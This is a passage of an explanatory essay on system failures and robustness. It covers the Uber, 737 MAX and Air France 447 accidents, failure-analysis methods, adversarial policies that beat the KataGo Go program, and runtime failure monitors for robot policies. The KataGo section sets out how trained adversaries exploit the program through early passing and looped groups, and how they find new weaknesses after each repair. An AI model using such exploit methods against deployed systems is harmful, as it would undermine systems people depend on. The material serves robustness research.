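The employee was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely checked recordings from the driver-facing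 camera. The NTSB listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs among the other contributing factors.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the one-second pause, let the car brake hard to make a collision less severe, and moved its radar to another frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. It also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away.

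When Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software correctly labelled the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is encouraging, but developers who already know about a crash are almost certain to fix that particular one. Uber had introduced the pause to prevent needless hard braking, and it told NTSB that false alarms did not increase without it. At that point, however, Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

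### The 737 MAX: a loop that could not correct itself

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both, a faulty sensor led an automatic system to push the nose down. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, cleared the aircraft to fly again, it published a detailed review of the design that shows how a single wrong reading had such a large effect (FAA, 2020).

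The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The MAX's engines are larger than the previous model's and mounted higher and farther forward, which makes the control column feel too light near a stall. Boeing added a control law called MCAS, which tilts the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when the angle is high.

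With a working sensor, this forms an ordinary feedback loop in which the nose drops, the measured angle falls, and MCAS does not act again. If the sensor is stuck on a high reading, the reading stays high however far the nose drops. If the pilots used the electric switch on their controls to tilt the tail back, releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the tail by a set amount, regardless of its current position. For example, if each command moved the tail by 2 units and the pilots undid only 1, the tail would be 5 units out of place after five rounds, even though the sensor's error never grew. Eventually, the pilots couldn't hold the nose up with the control column alone.

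The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In the Indonesian crash, a repair had left the sensor miscalibrated, and nobody noticed. According to the official Indonesian findings, as quoted by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the log of an earlier flight had no record of a continuous stall warning or the emergency procedure the crew had used, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew about them. On the last flight, the pilots had to deal with several alerts, repeated MCAS commands and calls from air traffic control at once.

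The FAA first relied on pilots to handle the problem. Nine days after the Indonesian crash, it ordered crews to use a revised procedure if the tail moved on its own. The Ethiopian crash happened four months later.

Boeing then changed MCAS to compare both sensors and ignore them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It now acts only once each time the angle becomes high, and stops early enough that the pilots can still control the nose with the column. A separate monitor compares the two flight computers and shuts down faulty commands to the tail. The FAA also required that safety after any foreseeable failure of this system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

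Comparing the sensors makes a false command less likely, and the limits on MCAS keep a false command from building up. If both sensors were wrong in the same way, comparing them would not reveal the error, but the limits would still help.

### Air France 447: the fault is found and the crew takes over

The automatic systems on Air France flight 447 detected that their measurements disagreed. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. According to the French investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012), ice crystals probably blocked the plane's Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from air pressure. The speed on the captain's side fell from about 275 knots to 60 within moments.

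The computers rejected the readings, switched off the autopilot and automatic thrust, and changed to a control law with fewer protections against a stall. The Flight Safety Foundation describes this as the system "reacting as designed". These changes left two surprised copilots flying by hand at high altitude, in turbulence, while the captain was on a rest break.

The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. All the speed displays recovered from the original fault within 61 seconds, but the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

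The crew noticed that they had lost their speed readings but never started the procedure for it. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but no message on the crew's screens clearly reported this. Guidance bars on the display vanished and came back several times, and may have led the pilots to think they were doing the right thing. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand or handling unreliable speeds at high altitude.

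The stall warning made matters worse because it stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled, after sounding continuously for 54 seconds. The designers had made the system discard the angle of attack when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and the system could not give a warning without that angle. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. A pilot who judged each action by its effect on the warning would have concluded that pushing the nose down was a mistake. BEA does not claim that this is why the crew failed to recover, and the crew had already ignored the warning for nearly a minute before it stopped.

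Airbus and Air France already knew that this type of probe could ice up. The airline first fitted a newer type to one of its aircraft two days before the accident, but European regulators had decided not to require the change. The News Tribune reports that orders to replace the probes followed the crash. BEA also made 41 safety recommendations, including some on training, cockpit displays and airline oversight.

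### What cross-checking can and cannot do

When two sensors disagree, the computer can tell that one is wrong, but not which one. MCAS can switch off when this happens, because the aircraft needs it only in unusual manoeuvres, but pilots can't do without airspeed so easily. A third airspeed sensor allows a majority vote, but ice can block all three probes. A different kind of measurement is a better check. Satellite positioning, for instance, doesn't ice up, but it gives speed over the ground, so the computer would also need an estimate of the wind to work out airspeed.

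The Tempe car already had three kinds of sensor, and more of them might not have helped. Its software failed to classify the object consistently and discarded the record of where the object had been. A planner can avoid an object that hasn't been identified. An object that starts 5 metres to the side of a car's path and approaches it at 1.25 metres per second will reach the path in 4 seconds, whether it is a bicycle or a pedestrian. Designers can keep an object's recorded positions and speed when its label changes, and use the label to refine the prediction of where it will go.

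### Handing control to a person

All three designs relied on people to handle what the machine couldn't. Uber's system gave its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond, so its real safeguard was an employee watching the road without prompting. The NTSB cites a large body of research showing that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that they become less likely to notice a failure as failures become rarer. Making an automated system more reliable can therefore make the person backing it up less likely to catch the failures that remain.

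The Air France crew were awake and trained, but their training had covered too little of the situation the failure put them in. The kart-racing policy had a similar gap when it learned only from good laps. Although people and policies learn in very different ways, both need to practise from the states that failures lead to, including the confusing ones. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but most of those trips probably taught the system as little about an unusual crossing as the good laps taught the kart policy about recovery.

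A designer can also give people more time to respond. The Air France crew needed to set the aircraft's pitch and thrust to suitable values, which doesn't require a speed reading. If the computers had held both steady for a minute, with a clear warning that the speed readings disagreed, every display would have had time to recover from the icing. Turbulence might have made that harder, and the idea would need testing in a simulator. The same test could measure how long surprised pilots take to understand the problem and regain control. The automatic system should then be able to keep the aircraft safe for longer than the slowest pilot needs.

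## How are failures searched for, and does repairing them make a system robust?

Investigators found the faults in the Tempe car and the 737 MAX only after people had died. Engineers try to find such faults earlier, usually by analysing the design, then searching in simulation, then running trials. After repairing the faults they find, they have to judge whether the system is robust or merely free of those faults.

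### Analysis on paper

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military introduced in the 1940s, works from parts to consequences. Engineers list the parts, ask how each could fail, and trace the effect on the whole machine. They rate the severity, the likelihood and the difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiply the ratings to get a priority number. This could be one row for a robot that delivers groceries along pavements:

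| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | The lens fogs up and the camera reports no distances | The map shows free space where a child is standing, and the robot drives on | 9 | 4 | 6 | 216 |

If the robot checked its lens before every trip, the difficulty of detection might fall to 2 and the priority to 72. The multiplication is crude, though, because a minor fault with ratings of 2, 6 and 6 would also score 72.

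System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, works from unsafe control actions to their causes. For each command in the system, engineers ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too early or too late. A row for the same robot might be:

| Control action | When it is unsafe | Possible cause | Requirement |
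|---|---|---|---|
| The planner tells the robot to cross the road | A car is approaching | A parked van hides the car, so the planner treats the road as clear | Cross only with a long enough view in both directions |

If crossing takes 8 seconds and cars travel at 13 metres per second, the robot needs a clear view of 104 metres. Every part works as designed, so an analysis that starts from broken parts could easily miss the problem. That makes STPA a better fit for trained networks, which often fail even though no part is broken. But neither method can predict which images a network will misread, and both depend on what the engineers think to ask.

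### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing hands part of that work to a program. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it in 2015 to test a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. The program runs a simulator and chooses the disturbances at each step, such as a noisy sensor reading or a pedestrian changing direction. Among all the sequences that end in a failure, it looks for the one with the highest value of

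Σ ln p(xₜ),

where p(xₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t. The program learns by trial and error. It loses points for unlikely disturbances, and many more if the run ends without a failure, with a smaller penalty the closer the run came to one.

Suppose the delivery robot can hit a pedestrian in two ways. The pedestrian might leap in front of it, with a probability of one in a million. Or the pedestrian might slow down just as the robot's camera is dazzled and a wheel slips, where each of these three events has a probability of 1 in 20. If the events are independent, the combination has a probability of 1 in 8,000. That makes it 125 times as likely as the leap, so an engineer should deal with it first, even though no single event in it looks alarming.

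The result depends on how accurate the simulator and its probabilities are. The probability of the most likely path to failure also isn't the overall failure rate, because thousands of less likely paths may have a higher combined probability. Some searches therefore look for a variety of failures. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a program that looks for many different situations in which a game-playing policy does badly. It belongs to the same family of methods as the map of gaits for damaged robots, and it doesn't need to train an opponent.

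### Sorting errors into groups

A search may return thousands of failures, which are hard to act on until they are sorted. For an image classifier, a program can group the misclassified photographs by similarity and use a vision-language model to describe each group, for example "bicycles seen from behind at night". An engineer can then collect more photographs that fit the description.

Some groups will look bad by chance. If a classifier misreads 5% of photographs at random and a program examines 200 groups of 20, about three groups will contain four or more errors. The engineer should therefore check each description on new photographs before treating it as a failure mode.

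In *VisGym*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors models made on tasks that take many steps, such as finding a way through a maze or moving a simulated robot arm. The best of 12 models, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in 46.6% of easy tasks and 26% of hard ones. The researchers used another model, GPT-4.1, to list what went wrong in each attempt and group the results. Four patterns appeared across many tasks: the models repeated the same action, lost track of what had already happened, stopped before reaching the goal, or ignored what the picture showed.

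These labels describe behaviour, and the team ran separate experiments to look for causes. When they replaced the pictures in four puzzles with text, GPT-5 did much better on most of them, often tripling or quadrupling its success rate. Its main weakness on those puzzles was probably vision, not planning. Models also did better with about four turns of history than with the full record, which suggests that designers could reduce some errors just by trimming it.

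Grouping failures can also indicate which remedy to try. *Body and Soul* (2026) found that a robot chose the wrong target in 24% of its failures and lost track of the task's order or progress in 19%. The paper divides failures of execution by whether the policy has ever completed the same task in another trial. If it has, trying again may well work, but otherwise the task probably requires a new skill.

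### What a clean test proves

Suppose a robot completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 300 clean trials, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A fleet that makes 1,000 deliveries a day could still have up to ten failures a day. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean trials.

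The trials have to be independent. If the 300 trials were 30 repeats of ten routes, and every repeat of a route has the same outcome, the engineer has only ten independent trials and a limit of about 26%.

The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. Suppose all 300 trials took place in dry weather, but it rains during a tenth of deliveries. The trials put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate in dry weather but provide no evidence about rain. If the robot failed every time it rained, its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. The trials also have to start again after a software update, since the earlier ones tested the old version. And if someone is deliberately looking for the robot's weaknesses, the conditions it meets are no longer a random sample.

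### Superhuman Go programs, beaten and retrained

The best evidence on repair comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than ordinary players, combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. It learned by playing against itself, which might be expected to leave few weaknesses because a player's job is to resist an opponent.

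Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but otherwise played by the normal rules. With 0.13% as much training as KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by tricking KataGo into passing, which ended the game while KataGo was behind.

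The team then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and trained the adversary again. The new adversary led KataGo to build a group of stones that curved into a loop. KataGo misjudged whether the group was safe and let the adversary capture it. Against the protected version, the adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% when it examined 4,096 positions per move. Even when the unprotected version examined 10 million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of games.

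Amateurs can beat this adversary, so it isn't strong at Go in general. People can also learn its trick. *Human games*, a page from the same project, reports that the Go expert Kellin Pelrine used the trick to beat a leading program in 14 of 15 games.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from looped positions. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a version trained this way, released in May 2023, beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search.

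Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was Wu's looped positions. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the way a convolutional network processes the board in small patches.

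| Defence | Positions KataGo examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Looped positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Looped positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

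The adversary with the 91% win rate found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The other adversaries all used loops again, with small variations that people handle as easily as the original. KataGo seems to have learned the examples but not the general idea.

The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary in the team's tests. By the 3/n rule, a long enough run of wins would put its loss rate against that opponent below any chosen figure. But that limit would not apply to the next adversary, which learned to exploit KataGo's new weaknesses.

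The defences did help when KataGo examined many positions. According to *Beyond the Board*, the adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. The adversary that won 81% after the nine rounds won 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions. But at 256 positions, the second adversary learned to win most of its games with less training than the original adversary had needed against the undefended KataGo. A repair is better measured by how hard the system is to attack successfully than by its win rate against old attacks, and by that measure the nine rounds helped only when KataGo searched deeply.

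Tseng and colleagues still see a possible way to make such programs robust, because defending against any fixed attack takes relatively little computing. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. A faster way to generate varied attacks might therefore let a program learn from enough of them to become robust.

### What has happened since

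In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2025) tried a network that alternates between convolutional layers and transformer layers, which can compare distant parts of the board. They started 720 games from positions that already contained a loop. The original adversary beat an ordinary convolutional network in 70.4% of these games and the mixed network in 23.9%.

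The mixed network seems to judge loops better, but the team didn't train an adversary against it. This matters because Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary but 78% to a version retrained against it, even though the transformer searched far more deeply in the second test.

In quantum computing, too, a repair fixed one weak spot but left the system vulnerable at another. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an adversary that attacked a network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Retraining the network cut the attack's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. A newly trained adversary then succeeded mostly at a different spot, while successes at the original weak spot fell by 96%.

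In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026), Wu says KataGo now correctly evaluates most of the looped positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". He thinks the network has learned rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for loops, which are very rare in its practice games. More examples help, but loops can combine with other features of the board in too many ways for examples to cover. People usually need only a few examples once someone explains the idea.

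### Repairs that carried over

The ban on early passing worked. Wang and colleagues checked the later adversary's wins and found none that relied on the passing trick. The ban works in every position because it forbids the failure itself, whereas extra training examples only make the failure less likely in similar positions. It weakened KataGo slightly, and the protected version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unprotected one. Engineers can write such a rule only for failures they can define exactly, and nobody has found an equally simple rule for loops.

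Varied training has also helped systems handle conditions they were not trained on. Training on restyled photographs made Mummadi and colleagues' networks better at recognizing corrupted ones, and training on randomly generated bodies helped LocoFormer control unfamiliar robots.

In both cases nothing was searching for the system's remaining weaknesses. Fog doesn't change in response to a repair, so covering the range of likely fog may be enough. Repair is much harder against an opponent that adapts, as both Go and adversarial training for images show. Either way, engineers should test a repair by running a new search with at least the original budget, not just by replaying the old failures.

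### Robot policies outside their training

Many new robots run on vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these models succeed at up to 80 to 90% of tasks they trained on, but only 30 to 60% of new ones. *SAFECAST* (2026) likewise describes them as sensitive to changes between training and use. With failure rates this high, engineers can't expect to fix every problem in advance, so many now add a monitor that checks for failure while the robot works.

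Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, monitor how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and how uncertain its policy is about what to do. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network to copy the output of another, random network on observations from successful runs. The two outputs are similar for familiar scenes and differ for new ones. To measure uncertainty, they draw many possible plans from the policy at each step and calculate how scattered the plans are. A choice between two clear options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, counts as less uncertain than a shapeless spread of movements.

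The monitor needs no examples of failure, only 10 to 50 successful runs to set its thresholds. The team tested several versions on five tasks, including folding a rope and pushing a chair:

| When the alarm sounds | Failures caught | Average time of alarm, as a share of the longest run | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals high, sensitive threshold | 91% | 30% | 35% |
| Both signals high, strict threshold | 72% | 47% | 16% |
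| Either signal high, sensitive threshold | 100% | 2% | 95% |

The last version is useless because it stops nearly every run immediately. Even the first version raises many false alarms when the robot usually succeeds. If a policy succeeded in 900 of 1,000 runs, the first version would flag 91 of the 100 failures and 315 of the successes, so only 22% of its alarms would be real.

The strict threshold has a mathematical limit on false alarms, which the team set at between 1 and 10%, but the actual rate was 16%. The limit holds only for runs like those used to set the threshold. Many test runs had different objects or starting positions, which probably explains much of the excess. The same weakness undermines the 3/n rule.

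### Which signal to watch

Unfamiliarity is a less useful warning sign for a robot that constantly receives new tasks, because the robot may handle many of them well. *SAFE* therefore trains a small network to detect failure from the VLA's internal activity, using successful and failed runs from several tasks, and tests it on other tasks. The network gave a random failed run a higher warning score than a random successful one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was a modest improvement over the best of the other methods, which reached 74%.

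*RESETTLE* (2026) monitors disagreement among the movements the policy proposes, so it misses failures in which the policy is consistently wrong. One robot put the butter down outside the basket and another picked up the wrong object, both without any sign of hesitation. A check on whether the task is progressing should catch such mistakes, though often only after they happen.

On a real robot, the monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) caught 8 of 11 failures, a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. It gave one false alarm in eight successful runs, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be from under 1% to about 50%.

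Measuring how early an alarm comes requires knowing when the failure began. *FailureSpot* (2026) labels recordings frame by frame, marking when the robot first clearly went off course and when it got back on course, if it did. If a robot misses a cup and then picks it up, an alarm after the miss correctly detects an error but wrongly predicts that the task will fail.

### After the alarm

An alarm improves the success rate only if the robot then does something that works. Take a policy that succeeds in 60% of runs, and give it the sensitive monitor that catches 91% of failures and flags 35% of successes. If the robot simply stops at every alarm, its success rate falls to 39%. If it recovers and finishes the task after a share r of alarms, the rate is

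0.39 + 0.574r,

so r has to exceed 37% before the monitor raises the success rate at all. With the strict threshold, the figure is 25%. Stopping may still be worthwhile where a failure could injure someone or break the robot.

*Body and Soul* identifies recovery, not detection, as the bottleneck. It cites work by Soddy and colleagues, who could predict a policy's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably improved its success rate. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes a robot that normally received a specific goal to recover towards. When researchers removed this goal in a test on two tasks, its monitor detected failures as well as before, but the robot's success rate fell from 95% to 85%.

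Choosing the right recovery often requires knowing what went wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a monitor on a real robot could identify the type of failure at its first alarm. It was right 54.3% of the time on familiar tasks but only 21.7% on new ones, where guessing would score 20%. The robot in *ReCoVLA* (2026) has a separate recovery policy for each type of failure it practised in simulation, but for any other type it continues with the ordinary policy that just failed.

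A person can deal with failures that the robot doesn't recognise. In *Recova* (2026), a vision-language model monitors the robot and decides when to intervene. The robot then uses a learned recovery skill if it has a suitable one, and otherwise a person takes over. The system records the person's actions as a demonstration for later training, much as DAgger collects an expert's corrections. But the robot keeps moving while the model is deciding, so a designer has to make sure that nothing irreversible can happen during that delay.
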